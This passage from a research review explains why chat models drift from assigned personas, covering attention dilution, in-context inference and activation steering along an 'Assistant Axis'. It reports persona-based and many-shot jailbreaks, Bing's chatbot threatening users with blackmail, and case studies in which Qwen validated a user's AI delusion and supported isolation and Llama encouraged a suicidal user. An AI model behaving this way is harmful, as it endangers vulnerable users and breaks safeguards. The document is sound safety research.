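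Later experiments give some evidence that attention to instructions affects how well models follow them. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) described a method that raises an instruction's share of attention only when it falls below a target. With a target of 10%, the method raises the share to between 9.1% and 10%. They tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Over five turns, accuracy in following instructions fell by an average of 18.2% without the method and 9.3% with it. An extreme target made the output incoherent.

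Restoring attention thus prevented about half of the loss. But the same method also improved accuracy on single prompts by 26% on average, with no long conversation to dilute attention, so emphasising an instruction evidently helps whether or not attention to it has declined. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested the role of dilution more directly in multi-turn conversations. A boost that grew with the length of the context, to counteract dilution, improved compliance no more than a constant boost of the same average size. If dilution were the main cause of drift, the growing boost should have worked better.

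Attention weight is also a poor measure of influence. A token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is small. Trained models often give heavy weight to the first token of the context, which researchers call an attention sink, even though that token carries no information specific to the prompt. Li and colleagues' π(t) includes the first token, so it may partly measure a sink.

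A prompt can also influence a reply whose tokens don't attend to it directly, because tokens in between carry information forward. Xiang calls this relay. Some gpt-oss layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so in a long chat their π(t) is zero and they can get information from the prompt only indirectly.

To measure influence itself, Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and compared the activations at each point in that text. Any difference had to come from the prompts. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt in tokens and α is the rate of decay. Pure dilution would give an α of 1. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With an α of 0.6, making the text eight times longer leaves 29% of the difference, compared with 12.5% under pure dilution.

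Untrained networks of the same design had values of about 0.2 to 0.5, so training had made the prompt's trace fade faster. Xiang attributed this to the suppression of relay early in training. Dilution was also a cause, because cancelling it in networks at an early stage of training stopped the trace from fading. These results come from small models, such as one with 160 million parameters, and from texts of at most about 2,000 tokens.

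Xiang's finding is compatible with the stretches of level attention that Li and colleagues saw. Those stretches occurred while the model was writing, whereas people wrote the text that followed Xiang's prompts. In an ordinary chat, the model writes much of the context, and its replies can preserve an instruction's effects regardless of how much attention the instruction itself still gets.

### Length compared with earlier replies

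Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its earlier replies. In the first user message they put one of 28 instructions that a program could check, such as to start each response with the word "Indeed". They then filled the conversation with questions and answers from a dataset and tested the model's reply to a final question after 10, 25 or 50 turns in total. They left the dataset's answers unchanged in one version, altered every answer to follow the instruction in another, and altered every answer to break it in a third.

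At 50 turns, all three versions of the conversation were between 4,600 and 4,900 tokens long, so dilution was nearly the same in each. But Llama 3 70B complied with the instruction 77.5% of the time when the earlier replies had followed it and 16.1% of the time when they had broken it. When the earlier replies had followed it, going from 10 to 50 turns lowered compliance by less than six percentage points.

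A model can accidentally obey an instruction that only forbids a word or a letter, so instructions about style are a better test. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 70B's replies that complied with style instructions at 50 turns.

| Earlier replies | No instruction | Instruction in first message only | Instruction in every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.1 | 27.7 | 33.9 |
| All break it | 1.5 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
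| All follow it | 57.7 | 88.5 | 91.5 |

The model complied more than half the time after 49 replies that followed the instruction, even when the instruction itself never appeared in the conversation. After 49 replies that broke the instruction, it complied only 30% of the time, even though every message, including the last, contained the instruction. Dilution is unlikely to explain that failure, because the final message repeated the instruction alongside the question. The relative influence of the instruction and the earlier replies differed between models. Gemma 2 27B complied 34.6% of the time when 49 contrary replies followed an instruction at the start, and 25.4% of the time after 49 compliant replies without an instruction.

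Robinette and colleagues also tried to protect the instruction from dilution altogether. Their method, Instruction Guided Attention, runs one softmax over the instruction and another over the rest of the context, then mixes the two outputs in fixed proportions:

output = 0.6 × (instruction output) + 0.4 × (context output)

They tested it on conversations in which the early replies followed the instruction and a single reply, five turns before the end, broke it. The extra attention to the instruction raised average compliance in Gemma 2 27B from 46.4% to 83.1%, but lowered it in Gemma 7B from 56.7% to 41.0%, mainly because Gemma 7B often gave evasive replies that ignored the instruction. When Robinette and colleagues raised the instruction's proportion of attention from 0.6 to 0.8 in Gemma 7B, much of its output became gibberish.

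These experiments used Gemma and Llama 3 models and put the instructions in user messages, not a system prompt. The filler replies came from a dataset, so the experiments show how a model responds to a given history but not how often it would produce such a history itself.

### Instructions that compete with a habit

An instruction may also compete with something the model learned in training. *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) tested this with the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in ink of another colour and have to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that people must suppress it, which slows them down, but they stay accurate even on long lists.

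Patel and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing between one and forty words. When words and colours did not match, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty, according to the journal's news release, *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was stable up to twenty words and fell to 24% at forty. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives lower figures for forty words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude. The release also mentions similar results with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

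The models failed when the instruction to name colours conflicted with reading the words. They named colours almost perfectly when the image showed strings of the letter X, and they could read the words in lists of any length, so they were not simply losing their place in long lists. Patel told Dolan that transformer attention imposes only a "soft constraint" on an automatic response. Human executive control, the ability to hold on to a goal and suppress competing responses, can block the response outright. Unlike dilution, this explanation attributes the failure to the build-up of competing signals and the lack of a dedicated mechanism for overruling them.

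If Patel and colleagues are right, an assigned persona should be hardest to keep where it goes against the model's trained habits, as Marta's three-sentence limit does in a model that tends to write long answers. But their evidence is indirect, because the task used a single image rather than a conversation, and they inferred a fault in attention from wrong answers without measuring attention weights. Patel also said that few tasks have such a strong automatic response, that more training could probably extend the reliable length, and that models which wrote and ran code tended to solve the task perfectly. Patel regards running code as avoiding the test, though it is a solution for someone who only needs the instruction followed.

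### What holds for current models

Newer models still drift, but no one has shown that falling attention is the reason. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each play a student with ADHD in conversations of 28 messages. Without any intervention, the models expressed the persona less and less right up to the end. Leins and colleagues say this is consistent with both attention decay and interference from the growing context, but they did not measure attention. Restating the whole persona during the conversation slowed the decline without stopping it, so distance from the original description is unlikely to be the whole cause.

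Dilution also does not easily explain why some models drift more than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions. Some moved substantially away from the Assistant persona, while others drifted little. Neither model family nor being a reasoning model predicted which ones would drift. Every model that uses softmax attention is subject to dilution, so the differences must come from something else, such as how each developer trained its model.

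Compaction did not reliably reverse the drift in those sessions either. A shorter context gives the opening instructions a larger share of attention, so under the dilution hypothesis the persona should have recovered. It may not have recovered consistently because a summary can preserve the style of the conversation it replaces.

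## How examples in the context count as evidence about who is speaking

In the experiment by Robinette and colleagues, Llama 3 70B often kept using a style after 49 replies in that style, even when no message had asked for it. One explanation is that a model uses the text so far as evidence about what kind of speaker wrote it, then writes what that speaker would say next. If so, a persona would last as long as the context made it the most likely speaker, and would start to drift when newer text made a different speaker more likely.

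Unlike dilution, this could also explain why the chatbots that Li and colleagues studied began to follow their partners' instructions. People who write to each other usually share a language, so when one writes in French, that is evidence that the other will too.

### Playing a part without settling it in advance

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described a chatbot as a base model playing a character. A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining. If its context opens with a description of a character and some sample dialogue, the most likely continuation is something that character might say. The description is always short, so the conversation soon adds to it or overwrites it, and a user can accidentally lead the model into a different role. In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine told users it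 loved them and threatened others with blackmail. Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that training text contains many rejected lovers and rogue AIs for a model to imitate.

An actor usually knows the part beforehand, but a model can play a character whose details aren't settled yet. Shanahan and colleagues compared this to a game of twenty questions in which the model claims to have thought of an object. Each answer fits the earlier ones, and at the end the model names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object, so it had never chosen one. Marta's children are similarly unsettled, because her instructions don't mention any. If the novelist asks and Marta says she has two sons, she has two sons for the rest of the conversation, but regenerating that reply might have given her none.

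A model could commit to a choice by writing it in hidden reasoning, as Shanahan and colleagues noted. But it would lose that choice if developers removed past reasoning from later turns.

### Learning from examples as inference

The role-play view describes behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues took no position on what happens inside the network. Xie, Liang and colleagues gave a mathematical version in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicts later observations.

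Their example is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, a model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability, although no ordinary document runs like that. A biography goes from name to nationality to occupation, not on to another name. Xie and colleagues argued that a network learns to predict documents by working out what kind of document it is reading. They called this hidden property a concept. Each prediction then averages over the possible concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes them:

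p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

Together, n examples multiply the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by exp(n · r). To find r, divide each example's probability under the wrong concept by its probability under the right one, take the logarithm, and average over the examples. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's relative weight to e⁻⁵ of its starting value, which is less than 1%.

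Xie and colleagues proved that a model infers the right concept if the examples distinguish it from the alternatives by more than the error from the prompt's unusual format. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the right concept is among those it learned. For personas, this would mean examples can select only a kind of speaker the model can already imitate.

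Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on a small artificial dataset they generated, in which a hidden concept governed each document. The networks learned from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy improved with more examples and with longer ones. The hidden concepts were crucial to this ability.

### An assistant with too little description

The Assistant persona began as a set of examples in a model's context. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic turned a pretrained network into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's message (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). The network had to infer who was speaking in those conversations.

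The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes in *the void* (2025) that training text contained people, fictional robots and simple chatbots, but no AI of the kind the examples portrayed, so the examples left most of the character open. Nostalgebraist argues that developers chose some of its traits, perhaps without much thought, and that models made up the rest. Jan explains in *Jan's shortform* that text about chatbots then entered the training data of later models and gave those models more information about what such an assistant is like.

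One reader of *the void* compared a model voicing a persona to a writer inventing dialogue for an alien called a xyzzy. The writer knows about the alien's planet and evolution but not what it would say about video games, so they make something up and build on it. On this account, a persona should be least stable where neither training nor the prompt has settled a trait, because whatever the model happens to say first becomes evidence for what it says later.

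Other readers doubted that pretraining text matters so much. One imagined a model with only two personas, good and bad, and argued that more discussion of dangerous AI in the pretraining text might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits", but post-training would shift it far more. Another reader replied that many different characters would behave equally well during post-training, so post-training can't select between them.

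A separate objection was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies, may make inference unnecessary. A model rewarded for stories that end in a wedding party can assume that ending instead of inferring it from the story so far. Its persona would then be more like a habit than a conclusion drawn from the context. This may vary by trait. Politeness, which developers reward constantly, could be a habit, while an opinion about ferries is more likely to depend on the conversation.

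Marks and colleagues extended the idea of inference to training by asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users' messages asked for insecure code. Writing a security hole on request shows only that the writer follows instructions. By the same reasoning, a cruel speech should be strong evidence about the assistant if it produced the speech unasked, but weak evidence if the novelist ordered it for a villain. However, these experiments changed the models' weights, so they don't show that text in a context works the same way.

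### A formula for the probability of a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the inference view into a formula that predicts how many examples it takes to change a persona. They consider just two hypotheses. Under *c*, the speaker has a particular persona, and under *c′*, the speaker doesn't. For a context *x*, Bayes' rule gives

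p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds of the persona after reading the context. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples, and the second is how much better the persona predicts the examples than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)) converts log odds back to a probability. Log odds of −3, 0 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 5%, 50% and 95%.

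Bigelow and colleagues estimate the evidence by assuming that each answer inconsistent with a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. In their main experiments, every answer fits the persona, so the log-likelihood of *c* isn't lowered, that of *c′* falls by the same amount for each of the N answers, and the evidence grows in proportion to N. Xie and colleagues described the same steady accumulation.

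Measurements on real models show something slower. The improvement from each further example shrinks as a power of the number already seen, roughly A / n^α for the n-th example. Adding these up from 1 to N gives approximately

A · N^(1−α) / (1 − α)

The log evidence ratio is γN^(1−α), where γ = A / (1 − α) and α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means that later examples count for less.

Steering enters as a change in the prior. Suppose that a model represents the persona along a direction in its activations, and that the log odds rise in a straight line along it. Adding *m* times the direction's vector then raises the log odds by a constant multiple of *m*, whatever the context contains. With *b* for the log prior odds and *a* for the effect of one unit of steering, the full formula is

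log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The crossover point N\* is the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not. Setting the log odds to zero gives

N\* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is 1.5 times the square root of N. The last column below adds steering against the persona, with a·m = −1.5.

| Examples (N) | Evidence | Log odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability, steered |
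|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 5% | 1% |
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 25 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 82% | 50% |
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 95% | 82% |

The crossover comes at 16 examples without steering and at 25 with it. Without steering, the first four examples supply as much evidence as the next twelve, but they raise the probability by only about five percentage points, compared with 45 for the next twelve. A change of persona can therefore look sudden even though the evidence for it has accumulated from the start, at a slowing rate.

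Strengthening the prior gives disproportionately more protection. With α = 0.5, doubling *b* from −6 to −12 quadruples the crossover from 16 to 64 examples. We can also apply the formula to the dispute about pretraining text. Two bits, or 1.4 in these units, would lower the crossover from 16 to about 9 if added to a prior of −6, but only from 1,600 to about 1,530 if post-training had pushed the prior to −60.

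### Tests on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that post-training discourages: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had a thousand questions about whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that suited the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer.

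The context contained up to 128 of these questions, each with the persona's answer in the assistant's place, and ended with a new question. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability that the model gave the persona's answer at each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random selections of examples. They then fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to the 725 averages for each persona and model.

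To test the formula's predictions, they left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and fitted the formula to the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities, averaged across the five personas, and 0.97 for crossover points. Results were similar for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen's correlation for crossover points was lower, at 0.91. The formula also fitted a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, but that model took on the personas after only a few examples.

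The most informative result is that the effects of steering and examples add together. Under the formula, steering can move the curve left or right but can't change its shape, and this roughly held within a moderate range of steering strengths. Beyond that range the formula no longer fit well, and very strong steering pushed the answers towards an equal split between yes and no, even after many examples. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

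But the correlations are less impressive than they look. Most of the averages lie near zero or one, and any curve that rises at about the right place will correlate well with them. Every fit also included all 25 context lengths, so the formula was interpolating between steering strengths used to fit it. Someone trying to anticipate drift would want to predict the hundredth turn from the first twenty, which Bigelow and colleagues did not test.

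### From yes-or-no answers to conversation

Real personas appear in tone, response length, vocabulary and opinions, and seldom in yes-or-no answers. A model playing Marta might instead sound like the default assistant, a politer harbour-master or the novelist's own narrator, and a single number for "not Marta" doesn't distinguish between them. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only two-way concepts.

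Their examples were also far more uniform than a chat. The rule for counting mismatches covers mixed evidence, though they did not test it on mixed examples. In the worked example, 36 consistent answers give the persona a probability of 95%. If six of the 36 contradict it, they cancel six of the others, which leaves a net count of 24. The discount at N = 36 is 1.5 / √36, or 0.25, so the evidence falls from 9 to 6 and the probability falls to 50%. If real conversations behaved like this, a few lapses would make the persona much less probable. The rule gives the same result wherever the lapses occur, but models are sensitive to the order of examples. Xie and colleagues reproduced this sensitivity with their artificial data.

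Still, some evidence from more natural conversations fits the account. In Fraile Navarro's experiments, the Paul persona survived after its description was lost if the conversation had been rich in the persona, but usually not if it had contained only routine check-in messages. Such messages give little evidence of who is speaking, even when there are many of them.

The formula also helps predict many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long list of examples overrides a model's training and produces similar curves.

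### Whether the model is really inferring anything

The formula's fit to persona data doesn't show that a model has inferred anything about the speaker. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted it to a task with no persona, in which the examples labelled sentences from financial news with the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" systematically swapped, and the correlation was 0.96. The formula therefore seems to describe how models learn many kinds of pattern from examples. A model that adapted the answer to the most similar earlier question would also improve with more examples.

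Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the stronger claim directly. They used the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose that a model gives a gruff reply a probability of 80%. It writes a reply, adds it to the context and predicts again. The prediction may rise to 85% after a gruff reply and fall to 60% after a polite one, but the average has to stay where it was:

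0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%

Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in three experiments. They also found that uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. For conversations, the property implies that a Bayesian model's own replies should not shift its persona in any one direction on average, although the persona could still shift a lot in a single conversation. The test applies only loosely to chat because turns depend on each other and on the user.

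The discount in Bigelow and colleagues' formula departs from the ideal, since a simple Bayesian learner would give the hundredth example as much weight as the first. The discount could still be justified if examples overlap and later ones contain less new information, which is how *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) interprets the same exponent. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages, not individual conversations. They compare this to findings that people's separate judgements can be poor while the average is close to optimal. A model might look Bayesian on average over a hundred contexts but follow a cruder rule in each.

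*Belief or Circuitry?* proposes a way to distinguish inference from copying, using text generated from hidden graphs (sets of linked items). A model that weighs hypotheses should initially treat complicated graphs as less likely, giving them a lower *b*, while a model that copies recent tokens should show no such bias. But each link recurs less often in a complicated graph, which would also slow down a model that copies, so the test depends on separating *b* from γ.

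Marks and colleagues describe behaviour that is hard to explain if a chat model only predicts what each speaker would write. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin toss. Heads meant that the assistant would get a dice problem, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version of the same model typically gave each side about 50%. An assistant's preferences shouldn't affect how a user's coin lands, so post-training had changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the assistant's. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that training only updates beliefs about a character, though they still find the character a good guide to behaviour.

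More direct evidence would come from watching the supposed belief change inside the network. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attempts this with lists of first-person statements by one persona. It assigns each of several personas a vector, measures how much of each vector the model's activations contain, and examines whether the mixture starts out uninformative and moves towards the right persona as statements accumulate. The Llama measurements come from layer 6, which was chosen because the right persona stood out most there, a choice that favours the hypothesis. Even a clear result would not show whether the model uses the mixture to choose its words, because testing that requires intervening on the activations.

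## How the default persona is represented inside the model, and what moves it

To test whether activations control a persona, researchers have to measure something in them and then change it. Lu and colleagues did this for the Assistant persona. They used three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) because reading and changing activations requires access to the weights.

### From 275 roles to one axis

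Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up their 275 roles and to write five system prompts for each. They paired each prompt with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.

Another model judged how fully each response took on its role. For each role with at least ten full role-play responses, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at the tested model's middle layer to get a role vector. They did the same separately for partial role-play, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. They also averaged the activations from a further 1,200 responses, written without a role, to represent the default persona.

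Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Activations in these models have thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variation among the role vectors, so the characters differ from each other in relatively few ways. In ordinary chat responses, the same components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the responses' subject matter and sentence structure.

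The first component had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as a hive to individuals such as a teenager, but in Gemma it seemed to separate informal roles from systematic ones.

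The default persona was close to one end of the first component but not of the next nine. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of the others.

This suggested a simpler way to define the direction:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully role-playing vectors

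At the middle layer, the Assistant Axis and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 in all three models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because the first component is not guaranteed to separate the Assistant from other personas. A reply's position is its projection onto the axis, which is the dot product of its average activation with the axis. A high value means the reply is near the Assistant end.

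The position shows how far a reply departs from the default persona but not whether anyone intended the departure. Marta's replies should lie further from the Assistant end than default replies, as her publisher intends. If they moved back towards that end, she would be losing her assigned persona.

### What steering along the axis changes

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while still calling themselves an AI. Steering the models away from the Assistant end made them more likely to drop that identity. When Qwen played an economist and the user asked where it came from, it normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered, it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. Stronger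 steering pushed Llama and Gemma into mystical, poetic prose.

Steering the other way, towards the Assistant end, made models more resistant to persona-based jailbreaks, which assign the model a character who would agree to a harmful request. Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 of these. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering reduced the harmful answers significantly. The steered models seldom refused, and usually discussed the subject in a harmless way.

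Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the axis by taking it from chat models and using it to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. These pretrained models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions describing more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore already had a related meaning before post-training. Lu and colleagues concluded that it comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI. Marks and colleagues likewise argue that post-training brings out and refines a character the model has already learned.

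### Directions for single traits

The Assistant Axis summarises a whole character, but a persona can also change in one trait at a time. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for single traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to extract one. The researcher writes one set of prompts that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of what remains:

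persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

Researchers can steer with this vector, or project each reply onto it to follow the trait through a conversation.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted four such vectors from versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, saved at 17 points in pretraining. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Early vectors still steered the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. A stage of post-training that taught the model to prefer some replies over others weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors but did not remove it.

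Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, mapped 53 traits in two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. Zeng and colleagues called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering added at least 10. All nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. Steering raised the scores for exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) the most.

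A trait that already scores 95 has little room to rise, so some natural traits would have looked resistant to steering whether or not they were. The experiment also only pushed traits upwards, so it shows which unwanted traits a model could take on but not how easily it loses the good ones.

### Drift in four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues also tested whether conversation alone, without steering, could move a model along the axis. They used four kinds of conversation, which were coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user characters and gave each character 20 topics, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user, and they ran the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 in that role. The model under test had no system prompt, so any drift was from its default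 persona.

When helping with code and writing, the models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, their average position moved steadily away from the Assistant end and finished much lower. This difference appeared with all three models and all three simulated users.

Lu and colleagues also grouped the users' messages by meaning and compared the replies that followed. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions led to replies near the Assistant end. Four kinds of message led to replies far from it:

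- pressure on the model to reflect on its own processes
- demands that it describe what its experience is like
- disclosures of emotional vulnerability
- requests for writing in a particular voice

Writing help kept models near the Assistant end on average, but a user who asks for a passage to sound "rougher, more ironic" may still move the model away from it for a reply.

Fifteen turns is also short for a coding session. One session in *ContextEcho* ran to 9,643 agent steps, and models drifted mainly in how they identified themselves and in their tone. So a model can stay close to its default persona through an hour of debugging and still lose it in a much longer session.

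The simulated users are a larger uncertainty. People checked that the transcripts read naturally, but every user was a chat model trained to be an assistant. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compared the activation direction for the user's role with directions for assistant-like traits. The user direction pointed away from most of these traits, most strongly from being accommodating, rational and cooperative. A chat model that keeps some of them while playing a distressed person may go along when the conversation turns bad, where a real person would object or leave. The bias could also have the opposite effect, because a rational, cooperative user might be less upsetting than a real one.

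Modeling simulated users on documented cases can make them more realistic. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) built 30 simulated users from patterns in 40 sources, covering emotional dependence on an AI, belief that an AI is sentient, and spiritual or messianic beliefs. Lu and colleagues call for a study with human participants.

### How much depends on the latest message

A steady decline over 15 turns looks as though something is building up inside the model. Lu and colleagues tested this by fitting a regression to predict each reply's position from the embedding of the user message before it. An embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a text, and they used about 15,000 user messages per model.

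In a regression, the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the persona's position at each reply, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply.

We would expect this if each message sets the position afresh. In the invented example below, replies about code are always at position +2 and replies about grief at −2.

| Previous message | Latest message | Position of the reply | Change from the previous reply |
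|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | +2 | 0 |
| Code | Grief | −2 | −4 |
| Grief | Grief | −2 | 0 |
| Grief | Code | +2 | +4 |

The latest message is enough to predict the position, but the change in position also depends on the message before it. Conversations seldom switch subject, so most changes are zero whatever the latest message is about. Suppose code and grief are equally common subjects, and nine in ten messages have the same subject as the one before. The latest message then explains all of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in change.

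If the effects of messages accumulated, each message about grief would push the persona one step further from the Assistant end, wherever it already was. The latest message would then predict the change in the persona's position very well. It would predict the position less well, because the position would also depend on how many such messages had come before.

The regressions therefore suggest that the persona's position depends little on how far it had already drifted. It stays away from the Assistant end because the user keeps sending the kind of message that moves it away, and it moves further as those messages become more intense. If a user in a long conversation about grief asked for help with a spreadsheet, the next reply should be much closer to the default persona.

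One of the case studies partly supports this. Its first message told Qwen to play an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Qwen's reply was far from the Assistant end, and it gave unethical information on request. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, moved it back. It took several of these requests to return Qwen to its normal range, where it refused in half of the samples to help obtain a fake passport. This suggests that the latest message isn't the only influence.

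There are other reasons to think that history matters. In a real conversation, the twelfth message reflects the eleven before it and the model's replies to them, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. A message like "you're the only one who understands me" reveals a lot about what came earlier, so its embedding contains some of the history whose effect we want to separate from that of the latest message. The regressions also did not include the previous reply's position alongside the latest message, so they don't show whether adding it would have improved the prediction.

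A transformer's design also allows a persona to carry over through attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B, a prediction at the 101st token can draw on the previous hundred through 64,000 links, each carrying a vector of 128 numbers. Researchers could test for carryover directly by giving a model the same final message after many different conversations and comparing the replies. If drift depends only on the latest message, the persona should be at about the same position in every reply.

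### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether drift makes models less safe, as well as changing their tone. They combined 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to create 2,750 opening turns, and measured how far each first reply was from the Assistant end. They then continued each conversation with each of 440 harmful questions. First replies further from the Assistant end tended to be followed by more harmful second replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

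Correlations of that size mean that position explains 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Much of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so being near that end is good evidence of safety, but being far from it only shows that harm is possible. These models took on a role because a prompt told them to, and a model that has drifted to the same position over a long conversation might behave differently.

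Lu and colleagues looked at drift of that kind in three case studies, with a person or a model playing the user:

- **A delusion about AI.** A user told Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen hedged at first, but its position fell as the user kept pressing. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real".
- **Isolation.** A user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and a wish to withdraw from other people. Qwen promised to be there forever, supported the withdrawal and missed a possible reference to suicide.
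- **Suicidal thoughts.** A user became attached to Llama, which began cautiously and later claimed a special relationship. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged it.

In all three cases, the model's position fell as its replies became more harmful. Drift can therefore end in serious harm even when the user didn't set out to break the model's safeguards. We can't tell from these cases how often this happens, because Lu and colleagues selected conversations that might lead to worrying replies.

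### Activation capping

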